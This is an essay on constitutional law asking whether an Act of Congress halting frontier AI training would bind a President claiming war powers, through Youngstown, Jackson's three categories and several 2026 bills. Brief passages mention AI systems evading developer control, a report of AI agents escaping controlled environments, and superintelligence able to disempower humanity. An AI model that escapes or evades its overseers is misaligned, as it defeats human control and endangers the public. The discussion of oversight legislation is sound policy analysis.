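# Whether a statute halting frontier AI training would bind the President as commander-in-chief

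## The Steel Seizure case of 1952 and Jackson's three categories

Presidents have sometimes claimed that commanding the armed forces gives them the power to act against a law, and the courts have had to decide whether it does. Artificial intelligence could raise the question again. If Congress passed an Act ordering companies to stop training the most advanced AI models, a President who believed the country's defence depended on those models could order the training to continue, citing the war powers in Article II of the Constitution.

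Training is the stage of AI development in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs well on a large body of data. Frontier training means training a model at or near the largest scale yet used. The bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 set the threshold for it at 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. A statutory halt is an Act of Congress that stops frontier training, directly or through an officer's order.

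Lawyers usually start analyzing this kind of conflict with the Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Steel Seizure case. Six of the nine justices ruled that President Harry Truman had no power to take over the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. One of the six, Robert Jackson, wrote a separate opinion that sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done about them. His opinion has become better known than the opinion of the Court.

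### The clauses on each side

Article I, section 8 of the Constitution lists most of Congress's powers. Congress may regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, which is the usual basis for federal rules on private business and the obvious one for a rule about AI companies. It also holds much of what people loosely call the war power. It declares war, raises and supports armies, provides and maintains a navy, and makes rules for the "Government and Regulation" of the land and naval forces. Under section 9, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation by law, so even a government AI project depends on Congress for its funds.

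Section 8 ends with the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress make the laws needed to carry out its own powers and every other power that the Constitution vests in the government or in any "Department or Officer" of it. A supporter of a halt would rely on those last words, because they let Congress legislate about how a President uses presidential powers.

Article II is shorter and vaguer than Article I. The Vesting Clause gives the President "the executive Power", the Commander-in-Chief Clause gives the President command of the Army and Navy, and the Take Care Clause requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The President may also recommend bills and veto them, but two-thirds of each house can override a veto. A President who resists a halt will therefore have accepted the statute earlier, inherited it, or had a veto of it overridden.

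Both sides can use the Take Care Clause. A statute halting training would be one of the laws that the President must execute. But government lawyers argued in 1952 that a President who keeps a defence programme running in a crisis is executing the laws that Congress passed to create it, and a President defending frontier training could argue the same.

### The seizure of the mills

The dispute began late in 1951 over the terms of new labour contracts. The United Steelworkers gave notice on December 18 that its members would strike when the old contracts expired at the end of the month. Federal mediation failed, and on December 22 Truman referred the matter to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them. The union postponed the strike while the Board worked. When the Board reported on March 20, 1952, the union accepted its terms and the companies rejected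 them. Truman later told Congress that, apart from government operation of the mills, the only way to avoid a shutdown was to grant the companies a large price increase, which his officials believed would have wrecked the government's price controls. On April 4 the union called a national strike for one minute past midnight on April 9.

American troops had by then been fighting in Korea for almost two years, without a declaration of war, and had suffered more than 108,000 casualties. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, swore in an affidavit that a steel stoppage would soon cut production of weapons and munitions of every kind. Military goods took 84 percent of national output of certain alloy steels. Ammunition took 35 percent of another form of steel, and four-fifths of that ammunition was going to Korea. The companies did not contest these figures.

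A few hours before the strike was due, Truman issued Executive Order 10340, directing Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills and operate them. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman invoked "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as President and Commander in Chief, but named no particular statute as his authority. In the order's opening recitals, he cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, the fighting in Korea, and the need for steel in weapons, the atomic energy programme and the wider economy. A President ordering frontier training to continue could use almost the same recitals, replacing steel with AI models.

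Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said Congress might prefer some other course. He wrote again on April 21 that Congress could reject what he had done if it wished, but Congress took no action.

The companies sued Sawyer in the federal District Court in Washington. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge told the court that the seizure rested on the President's inherent executive power, not on any statute. Judge Pine accepted that a nationwide strike could do extensive damage, but in a passage Milestone Documents quotes from his opinion, he said that a "timorous judicial recognition" of unlimited executive power would do more. On April 30 he issued a preliminary injunction, a provisional order forbidding Sawyer to keep the mills. The Court of Appeals suspended it the same day. The Supreme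 Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and affirmed Pine's order by six votes to three on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure.

Because Truman lost the case, he returned the mills and the steelworkers walked out. The strike shut down most of the country's steel production for more than seven weeks, until the union and the companies settled in late July. The government had warned of such a stoppage, and the justices in the majority knew their ruling might lead to one. Justice William Douglas wrote that the emergency was undoubtedly serious but "did not create power". In his view, it marked an occasion for using power but did not settle who held that power.

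### The statutes that Truman passed over

Congress had already legislated about strikes in vital industries and about supplying the armed forces. The government conceded in court that none of this legislation authorized Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The concession hurt its case, because most of the justices in the majority treated the existing statutes as a reason to rule against him.

The Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, known as the Taft-Hartley Act, covered strikes that would "imperil the national health or safety". The President could appoint a board of inquiry and then, through the Attorney General, ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If the parties had not settled by then, the workers could strike, and the President had to report to Congress, which could pass a law to deal with the dispute. Congress had also considered letting the President seize plants,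 but the House rejected an amendment to allow it by more than three to one. Senator Taft told the Senate that Congress could pass a law to deal with a real national emergency if one came, and that he did not want to authorize seizures before then. Congress enacted the Act over Truman's veto.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 came closest to what Truman wanted. It let the President order goods that the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission needed, and take over the plant of any producer that refused or failed to fill the order in time. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that the word "fails" made this law broader than its predecessors of 1916 and 1940, which had covered only producers that refused. The 1948 act might well have covered a mill that could not deliver because its workers were on strike, but the government did not try to follow the act's procedure.

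The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the President to requisition equipment and have land and buildings condemned for defence, with compensation. Its chapter on labour disputes was based on voluntary settlement, and Truman had used that chapter to send the steel dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board. But he did not use the Act's property provisions, which his lawyers told the Supreme Court were "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

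Truman's lawyers argued, with some justification, that the government had complied with Taft-Hartley in substance, because referral to the Board had already delayed the strike by 99 days, longer than any injunction under that Act could have. Clark called the claim somewhat hyperbolic and added that, even if it were right, neither Act authorized a seizure at the end of the delay.

No statute expressly barred the President from seizing a steel mill. The justices in the majority who relied on Congress's will had to infer a prohibition from a rejected amendment, the remedies Congress had provided instead, and how carefully it had drafted earlier seizure laws. Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 such laws since 1916, all with conditions or time limits. If an Act ordered frontier training to stop, a court would not need to make these inferences.

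### The opinions

Each of the six justices in the majority wrote an opinion. Hugo Black's was the opinion of the Court, and the simplest. He wrote that presidential power must come either from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution. No Act authorized the seizure, and he found nothing in Article II that did. The government had cited cases upholding broad powers for commanders fighting in a theatre of war. Black accepted that "theater of war" might be an expanding concept, but not that it allowed the Commander in Chief to take private property to stop labour disputes from halting production. That was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He regarded the order as in effect legislation, since Truman had set out a policy, given reasons for it and authorized an official to make rules under it. Black also cited the rejected amendments as support, but on his reasoning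 the seizure would have failed even if Congress had never considered the matter.

Douglas reached the same result through the Fifth Amendment. Seizing a mill is a taking of property, for which the government must pay, and only Congress can raise the money. He therefore concluded that only Congress could authorize the seizure.

Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the separation of powers more complicated than Black had made it look. He left open what a President could do if there were no legislation at all, or if a seizure were short and ended automatically unless Congress approved it. He did not need to decide either question because, in his reading, Congress had withheld the seizure power in 1947 as clearly as if it had written the refusal into the Act. He also offered a test that helps the President's side and that later lawyers have often used. Under this test, a long, unbroken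 executive practice that Congress has known about and never questioned can count as a "gloss" on the words of Article II. His example was *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), in which the Court had allowed President Taft to withdraw public oil lands from sale although Congress had opened them to buyers. Presidents had made 252 such withdrawals over 80 years, but Frankfurter could find only three seizures of factories in comparable circumstances, all between June and December 1941.

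Clark agreed only with the result, and took the broadest view of presidential power of the six justices in the majority. He thought the Constitution gives the President extensive authority in a grave national emergency, but that where Congress has laid down procedures for that kind of crisis, the President must follow them. He took the rule from *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which arose from the undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. On the President's instructions, the navy captured a ship, the *Flying Fish*, that was coming from one. Chief Justice John Marshall thought the President might have had the power to order such captures if Congress had been silent. Since Congress had specified which ships could be seized, the instructions were unlawful and gave the captain no defence. This precedent would weaken a President's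 case for overriding a halt on AI training, because the Court applied the statute even to naval operations on the high seas during hostilities.

Harold Burton's concurrence agreed that Congress had reserved the seizure power to itself, but did not decide what a President might do if the country faced an imminent invasion or threatened attack, or if he issued a military command to a nation in total war. Burton noted that neither was true of Truman's seizure.

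Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He began with the undisputed scale of the danger and the laws by which Congress had committed the country to rearmament. Congress had appropriated 130 billion dollars for defence and military aid since the attack in Korea, and the guns, tanks and ships all needed steel. Vinson argued that a President with a duty to execute those laws could act to save the programmes until Congress had time to respond. He cited many precedents, including Washington's calling out of the militia in Pennsylvania, Lincoln's seizure of rail and telegraph lines, and Franklin Roosevelt's seizure of factories before and after Pearl Harbor. He complained that the majority had a "messenger-boy concept" of the presidency, in which an officer who was always on duty could respond to a disaster only by writing to Congress.

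Three votes for the President in a war looks like useful support for someone resisting a halt. Read closely, the dissent offers less. Vinson stressed that "there is no statute prohibiting seizure", that Truman had told Congress at once, and that he had promised to abide by whatever Congress decided. A President who overrides a halt could say none of these things except perhaps the second. Vinson did add that in *Midwest Oil* the Court had approved action contrary to an express statute, and a President's lawyers would quote him on that. But he also reproduced several pages of the government's brief in that case, and the brief disclaimed any authority "to disregard the wishes of Congress" on a subject within its control. (Its lead author was John W. Davis, who by 1952 was arguing for the steel companies.)

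Law professor Gordon Young (2007), in *Youngstown, Hamdan, and "Inherent" Emergency Presidential Policymaking Powers*, finds that four of the concurring justices and the three dissenters all left room for some presidential action in an emergency, and that all recognized that a refusal by Congress could affect whether the President had that power. Young says Jackson's opinion became something like the majority opinion because its categories were simple, flexible and sensible, and he takes the other justices' agreement as further support for reading it that way.

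### The three categories

As Roosevelt's Attorney General, Jackson had defended the seizure of an aircraft plant at Inglewood, California, in June 1941, and Vinson quoted that defense against him. Jackson replied that the earlier case differed in decisive ways, and that a judge cannot treat an advocate's statements to the press as authority, "even if the advocate was himself".

Jackson's premise was that presidential powers are "not fixed but fluctuate", depending on whether the President is acting with Congress or against it. He then grouped the situations in which a President's power might be in doubt, and called the grouping "somewhat over-simplified".

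- **Category one.** The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Authority is then at its maximum, because the President can add to the powers of the office "all that Congress can delegate". If a court strikes down the action even so, that usually means that the federal government as a whole lacks the power.
- **Category two.** Congress has neither granted the authority nor denied it. The President can rely only on independent presidential powers, but there is "a zone of twilight" in which the President and Congress may both have authority, or in which nobody is sure who has it. Inaction by Congress may in practice invite the President to act. Jackson expected the outcome here to depend more on events than on legal theory.
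- **Category three.** The President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is then "at its lowest ebb". What the President has left is "his own constitutional powers minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the matter".

The test in Jackson's third category matters most for a statutory halt. A court identifies which of the President's own powers bear on the action, then subtracts whatever power Congress has over the same matter. The President wins only if something remains. Jackson wrote that a court can uphold the President in this category only by "disabling the Congress from acting upon the subject", so the court must be willing to hold that Congress had no power to legislate on the point at all. The President cannot win just by showing that the action had some connection with a presidential power or that the reasons for it were good.

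Lawyers call a presidential power that remains after subtracting Congress's powers "preclusive", after Jackson's remark that a claim to authority "at once so conclusive and preclusive" calls for caution. Congress may not limit such a power by statute, so the President prevails even in category three. Taken literally, the subtraction might leave no such powers, since the Necessary and Proper Clause allows Congress to legislate about the execution of every federal power. Jackson, however, accepted that Congress cannot deprive the President of command of the army and navy, and in a footnote he treated the dismissal of certain executive officers as another exclusive power. Young observes that pardons and vetoes are also easy cases because the Constitution expressly grants them to the President.

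Jackson placed the steel seizure in category three. It did not fit category one because the government had conceded that Congress had not authorized it. Category two was also ruled out, since Congress had already legislated on the seizure of property through three statutory policies inconsistent with what Truman did: seizure of a plant that fails to fill a compulsory order, condemnation of property, and the Taft-Hartley procedure for strikes that endanger the general economy. Under category three, Truman had to show that the seizure of strike-bound industries was "within his domain and beyond control by Congress".

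Jackson concluded that the Vesting Clause did not give Truman the power to seize the steel mills. The government had argued that the clause grants all the executive power of which a government is capable, and Jackson asked why the framers would then have listed particular powers, some of them trifling. He answered the government's Take Care Clause argument by saying that executive authority reaches only as far as there is law, and that the Fifth Amendment protects property from executive action beyond that limit.

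Jackson spent longest on the Commander-in-Chief Clause. The government argued that the President had sent troops to Korea on his own constitutional authority, and that because the troops needed steel, he also had authority to secure it. Jackson said that he could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming". It would allow a President, whose conduct of foreign affairs is largely unsupervised, to gain mastery over the country's internal affairs by committing its forces to some venture abroad. He could reject the argument without deciding whether the Korean War was lawful, because even in a real war the Constitution makes Congress responsible for supply, giving it the task of raising and *supporting* armies and of *providing* and maintaining a navy. If Congress chooses to rely on private companies and free labour for its weapons, a lawful dispute that interrupts production does not entitle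 the President to take over the factories.

Jackson wrote that the Constitution makes the President commander of the Army and Navy, but that there are indications it did not also make him "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". A supporter of a halt would be most likely to quote this line from the opinion. Jackson cited the Third Amendment, which allows the military to lodge soldiers in private houses during wartime only in a manner that the law prescribes. Even then, a commander who needs shelter for troops still needs Congress. The same reasoning seems to apply to a steel mill or a data centre.

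Jackson's opinion also offers the President some support. He said that the Court should not use the case to shrink the President's lawful role as commander. He would allow "the widest latitude of interpretation" in protecting the President's exclusive command of the nation's armed force, at least when the President turns it against the outside world for the security of American society. He would not allow that latitude when the President turns it inward because of a lawful economic struggle between industry and labour. A President defending frontier training would argue that it falls within the outward use of force because the models exist to meet a foreign threat. Truman made the same argument about steel, with better evidence than most presidents will have, and Jackson was not persuaded. He focused on the order's target, a domestic industry, and gave little weight to where its products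 would end up. In his view, a President with no law to rely on could not seize property merely because it was "important or even essential" to the armed forces.

By that reasoning, a private company training a model resembles a mill making steel, and troops using a finished model in combat resembles command. A model that the military trains for itself in its own facilities falls somewhere between, and *Youngstown* did not decide that case. Jackson observed that Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces may "to some unknown extent" reach even command functions, but he did not try to say how far.

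Truman seized mills from owners who objected, whereas a President who told a willing laboratory to keep training despite a statutory halt would take nothing from it. Douglas's argument about compensation would therefore not apply, and Black's argument would be somewhat weaker. Jackson's would be just as strong, since it depends on whether Congress has forbidden the action and had the power to do so.

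Jackson also rejected the argument that an emergency gave the President additional power. He mentioned the Weimar Republic, whose constitution let the president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. German governments used the provision more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that was never lifted. In the United States, Jackson said, Congress passes emergency statutes in advance, and they take effect when there is a war or a proclamation. The Attorney General had listed 99 of them in 1939. Jackson therefore saw no need for an unwritten emergency power as well. He was less hopeful that Congress would use its position. Courts could confirm that the power to legislate for emergencies belongs to Congress, he wrote, but "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

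### Fisher's criticism

Jackson's framework is very highly regarded. The Robert H. Jackson Center, which is devoted to his memory, calls it "the gold standard for analyzing executive power" in its summary, *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion*. Louis Fisher, in *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*, thinks that people trust it too much. Fisher advised Congress on the separation of powers for four decades and is clearly not a partisan of the presidency, so his doubts deserve attention from anyone who expects the categories to make a halt secure.

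Jackson offered the categories as a starting point, not as a formula for settling disputes. Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk, wrote in 1981 that executive actions fall along a spectrum from express congressional authorization to express prohibition and do not fit neatly into three categories. Congressional authorization, which places an action in Jackson's first category, also does not guarantee that the action is constitutional. Roosevelt and Congress acted together against Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and later generations condemned their actions.

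Fisher's best evidence is a dispute in which two sets of competent lawyers applied the framework and reached opposite conclusions. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the government had been conducting warrantless surveillance since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concluded that the programme was incompatible with the statute on foreign intelligence surveillance and put it in category three, where presidential power is at its lowest. Two weeks later the Justice Department put the same programme in category one, where presidential power is at its height, on the ground that Congress had authorized the surveillance when it authorized military force after the attacks. If the framework can support both classifications, it is less useful for settling disputes than its admirers suppose.

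The 2006 dispute does show that the categories cannot settle what a statute means. The two sides disagreed about whether one Act of Congress had made an exception to another. They did not disagree about what would follow once that was settled, and the Justice Department's effort to get into category one suggests that its lawyers valued that placement. Young describes the categories as presumptions of differing strength for or against the President, and compares the framework to a partly built bridge, which narrows the possible end points without fixing one. That seems the right way to use it. Congress can also address the weakness Fisher identifies by stating in a halt that it covers training for military purposes and that no general defence or emergency law authorizes an exception. The President's lawyers would then have very little basis for arguing that category three does not apply.

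Fisher also objects that Jackson's line between force turned outward and force turned inward is artificial. He argues that Congress and the courts have restrained presidents abroad as well as at home, and cites *Little v. Barreme* as proof. He thinks Jackson's "widest latitude" echoes *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), where the Court called the President the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. The Court took "sole organ" from a speech John Marshall gave in 1800, and Fisher argues that it misread the speech, since Marshall was only defending a President who had carried out a treaty. If Fisher is right, this helps Congress, because the latitude for force turned outward is the most promising part of Jackson's opinion for a President who wants training to continue, and it has weaker historical support than Jackson gave it. Chief Justice John Roberts made a related point in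 2015, when he dissented from a decision that let a President contradict a statute in foreign affairs. He wrote that no President had prevailed in such a case in the country's "first 225 years."

Jackson wrote that "severe tests" apply in category three but never set them out, and Congress cannot fill that gap by drafting a statute carefully. Young says Jackson went from finding that Congress had forbidden the seizure to concluding that Truman lacked the power, with little explicit reasoning in between. That step was easy in the steel case because Congress plainly had authority over private industry and military supply. A President resisting a clearly worded halt would have to show that training an AI model is part of commanding the armed forces. Jackson explained at length why running a steel mill is not, but he declined to say what else the power of command might include.

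## Bills of 2026 that would stop or limit advanced AI work

A President falls into category three only by acting against something Congress has decided. As of early October 2026, Congress had passed no law halting frontier training, but members had introduced bills that would stop or restrict advanced AI work. Three of these bills show how much a law's effect on the President would depend on its wording.

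Congress can write a halt in three ways. It can let an officer order training to stop, require an officer to order a stop if the officer finds that a certain danger exists, or make training unlawful without any officer having to act. A President who wants training to continue has the most discretion under the first kind of statute and the least under the third.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of it concerns safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. Section 8 contains the stop authority, a named officer's statutory power to order training to stop.

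Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce "may issue an emergency order" suspending or restricting a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The Secretary must first find an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give help with a weapon that was not publicly available, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

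The Secretary must first issue a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make the full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date.

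A company can challenge a final order only in the federal District Court in Washington, D.C. The court may set the order aside if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. No court may review a provisional order before the final order is issued, except to hear a claim that the scheme itself is unconstitutional.

Suppose that a President wants a laboratory to keep training a model that worries the Secretary's staff. If the Secretary has issued no order, the President has nothing to override. The word "may" allows the Secretary to do nothing, so the President only has to ask for that and needs no war power. Truman did something that Congress had declined to let him do, whereas this President would be leaving an optional power unused. Because Congress gave the executive branch that choice, the decision belongs in Jackson's category one, or very close to it.

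Once an order exists, a President who told a laboratory to ignore it would be in real conflict with the statute. The President's permission probably would not protect the laboratory, just as the instructions in *Little v. Barreme* did not protect the captain who seized the *Flying Fish*. The company would face civil penalties of up to 10 million dollars per violation per day, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. But a President has little reason to tell a laboratory to ignore an order. Without a renewal, a provisional order and a final order together last no more than 135 days. The President could press the Secretary not to renew, or dismiss the Secretary sooner. The Attorney General, who also works for the President, decides whether to sue for the penalties.

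Obernolte's bill requires the Secretary to end a halt (the Secretary "shall rescind" the order) once the risk has passed or the company has met the conditions for lifting it. The bill does not require the Secretary to start one.

Congress could create that duty by changing "may" to "shall" in the first sentence of section 8. But the Secretary would still decide whether an imminent catastrophic risk existed, and a President could press the Secretary not to find one. Such a duty binds an administration more tightly when someone outside the administration determines whether it applies, or when it depends on a plain fact such as the size of a training run. The bill already partly provides for an outside determination. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, an outside verifier who determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the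 matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must then consider an emergency order but may decide against one.

Section 8 also has an exclusivity clause, a provision that makes a statute the only lawful means of doing a given thing. Congress put one in its 1978 law on foreign intelligence surveillance. Obernolte's clause protects companies. It covers only actions that limit a company's work on a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Any official who wants to impose such a limit must use section 8, and a company can sue if an official tries another route. The clause applies to "any department, agency, officer, or employee of the United States, including the President", but it does not require the President to respect a halt, because it does not restrict officials who want the work to continue.

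The bill could put a President in category three, but mainly for trying to stop training. Under the clause, no other law can authorize a restriction on these grounds unless it refers to section 8 by name. If a President alarmed about a model ordered a shutdown under a general emergency law, the order would conflict with that express prohibition.

Government projects are a further difficulty because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The drafters may have wanted to keep ordinary military operations, which kill people deliberately, from counting as catastrophes. If so, the exception covers harm that the government does with a model, but doesn't protect a company that loses control of a model while training it under a defence contract. The President's lawyers would prefer a wider reading that covers any training the government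 has commissioned. The word "lawful" would do little to limit that reading, since a President who claims war powers will say that Article II makes the training lawful.

A company could also exploit a smaller gap without the President's help. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company halfway through its first run of that size could argue that its model does not yet qualify and that the Secretary has nothing to suspend. But the definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has "initiated the training of" such a model, which suggests that runs in progress are covered. A court would probably prefer that reading, since otherwise the Secretary could not stop a dangerous first run until it had passed the threshold. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "is being trained" to the definition of a frontier model.

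Obernolte's text dates from July 22, 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills after AI agents had escaped controlled environments. Later that month, the Associated Press wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that Congress had so far done little to rein in the industry.

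### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a direct prohibition, as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. As described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of Obernolte's threshold. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules.

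If a President ordered a private laboratory to train a covered model during that pause, the case would fall in Jackson's third category, because Congress would be using its commerce power to forbid what the President was ordering. Jackson's opinion gives almost no support for the idea that Congress lacks power over training by private companies.

The bill would also ban artificial superintelligence permanently, but a President could contest that ban more easily than the pause. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as a system that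 exceeds human performance across most domains. A model could meet one definition and not the other. Even if the definition were settled, a President could produce experts to testify that a given model fell short of it. The dispute would then be about the model's abilities, and the President would not have to claim openly a power to defy the statute. Because computing power is easier to measure, the pause gives a court a firmer basis for category three than the permanent ban does, at least while the threshold stays where Congress put it. The Standard notes that the new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, and an administration hostile to the pause might try to raise it.

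If the administration did nothing, training would continue under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act until the Secretary acted, but it would stay paused under the Sanders and Casar bill. That bill's pause lasts until the administration has built a department and written its rules, so a President who refused to staff the department would prolong the halt.

A President who disliked the pause would do better to build the department quickly and fill it with officials who favoured permissive rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that developers would then need the government's authorization to develop or distribute advanced models and its approval before deployment. This licensing system would replace the direct prohibition on training, and its strictness would depend largely on the President's appointees. The Senate could refuse to confirm a secretary, and courts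 could review the rules, but neither check would make the department cautious. As with the FRONTIER Act, the President might get most of what he wanted without invoking Article II.

The sponsors' summary does not make clear whether the pause would bind a federal agency or its contractors. Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence, and they propose penalties for "any person or entity" that breaks or circumvents the pauses and prohibitions. They mention neither the Defense Department nor a national security waiver. The penalties suggest that they were thinking of companies and individuals, because entities would face what they call the "corporate death penalty" and people would face up to 20 years in prison. But the bill's purpose suggests wider coverage, because a model that could disempower humanity would be just as dangerous in a government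 data centre.

Both versions are still in committee. The House sent Casar's to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate sent Sanders's to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

### Whether "person" includes the government

If a President wanted the Defense Department to keep training models during the pause, government lawyers would probably argue first that the statute did not apply to the department. If they won, the President would stay out of category three without any ruling on war powers. They would invoke a clear-statement rule, under which courts read a statute as reaching the government or the President only if its text plainly says so. The Supreme Court has reached different results under such rules.

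In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents had tapped the telephones of a group smuggling alcohol. The Communications Act of 1934 provided that "no person" could intercept a message and divulge it without the sender's permission. The government argued that Congress had not meant to include federal agents. The Court disagreed and threw out the evidence. Justice Owen Roberts accepted that general words in a statute sometimes do not apply to the government, but only in two situations, and he found that wiretapping fit neither. One is where the statute would take away a recognized right or interest of the sovereign. The other is where applying it to officials would be absurd, as when a speed limit would stop a policeman from chasing a criminal.

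A supporter of the pause would rely on *Nardone*, because the pause is also a general ban on conduct and the engineers and officials who run a government project are persons in the ordinary sense. The government would answer that national defence is the kind of sovereign interest Roberts had in mind.

The aftermath of *Nardone* is a reason for caution about relying on general wording. In March 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson ordered the FBI to stop tapping telephones. In May Roosevelt sent him a confidential memorandum authorizing taps on suspected spies and subversives, writing that he was convinced the Court had never meant its ruling to apply to grave matters of national defence. The Justice Department also argued that the Act forbade only intercepting a message *and* divulging it, and that passing the contents around inside the government was not divulging. Later administrations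 continued the practice. Roosevelt thought the country was in danger, and he authorized the taps even though the statute had no exception for defence and the Supreme Court had already held that it covered federal agents. A halt that said "no person" without mentioning defence would invite the same treatment.

*Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019) is more helpful to the government. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to review a company's patent under a statute that allowed such a request from "a person who is not the owner of a patent". The Court held, by six votes to three, that a federal agency is not a "person" for this purpose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor presumed that Congress does not include the federal government when it uses the word, and she found nothing in the statute strong enough to overcome that presumption. The general definition of "person" in federal law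 lists individuals, corporations, partnerships and similar bodies, but not governments.

*Return Mail* does not overrule *Nardone*, and the two can be reconciled. In *Return Mail*, the Postal Service wanted an agency to count as a person so that it could use a procedure, whereas the agents in *Nardone* were individuals who had done what the statute forbade individuals to do. On that view, a ban on training by any "person" might bind the staff of a government laboratory even if it did not bind the agency. The word "entity" in the sponsors' summary also supports applying the ban to the government, since an agency is an entity in ordinary English. But the argument is uncertain, and a court worried about interfering with defence could rely on *Return Mail* to reject it.

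Contractors are an easier case because a private company is a "person" under the general definition and does not become part of the government by signing a contract with it. Private companies train most frontier models, so a President relying on the clear-statement rule would protect only the work the government does itself.

The Court applies a stricter version of the rule to the President personally. *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) began when Massachusetts lost a House seat after the 1990 census because the government had counted federal employees overseas, most of them military, in their home states. The state sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts review the actions of an "agency" for abuse of discretion. The Act's list of exclusions does not include the President. But Justice Sandra Day O'Connor held, out of respect for the separation of powers, that courts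 could not review the President's own decisions for abuse of discretion without an express statement from Congress.

*Franklin* matters most to a halt when Congress chooses who can order the stop. If a statute left the finding of danger to the President, a court could not review that finding for abuse of discretion unless the text expressly allowed it. A court could review a finding by the Secretary of Commerce in the ordinary way, which is a reason to prefer Obernolte's arrangement on this point. *Franklin* matters less to a direct prohibition, because a President does not train models personally. A court can direct its order at whoever runs the computers, just as the steel companies obtained an order against Sawyer rather than Truman.

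Congress can avoid most of these arguments with one sentence. The exclusivity clause in Obernolte's bill covers every department, agency, officer and employee, and then adds the President. The same words in a prohibition on training would satisfy both *Return Mail* and *Franklin*. His bill also shows the risk of using those words in only one part of a statute. An emergency order would bind the company, its affiliates and "any other person" who knowingly acts with the company to continue the forbidden work. That phrase might seem to cover a Defense Department official who helps a laboratory carry on. But the House text names federal officers and the President when it limits who may restrict training, and does not name them here. A court could reasonably conclude that the drafters knew how to include the government and chose not to.

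### Limits on the Defense Department

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, avoided the problem by naming the department she wanted to restrict. She introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill numbered S. 4113, on March 17, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. It would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI in three ways:

- to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
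- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or solely because of activities that the Constitution protects;
- to use lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

None of these would halt training. The department could train a model of any size as long as it did not use the model in the forbidden ways, and the bill opens by declaring that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI. Still, the bill gives a court better evidence of what Congress wants from the military than a general ban that applies to "persons" would. If a President ordered the department to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons, nobody could argue that Congress had meant to restrict only private companies.

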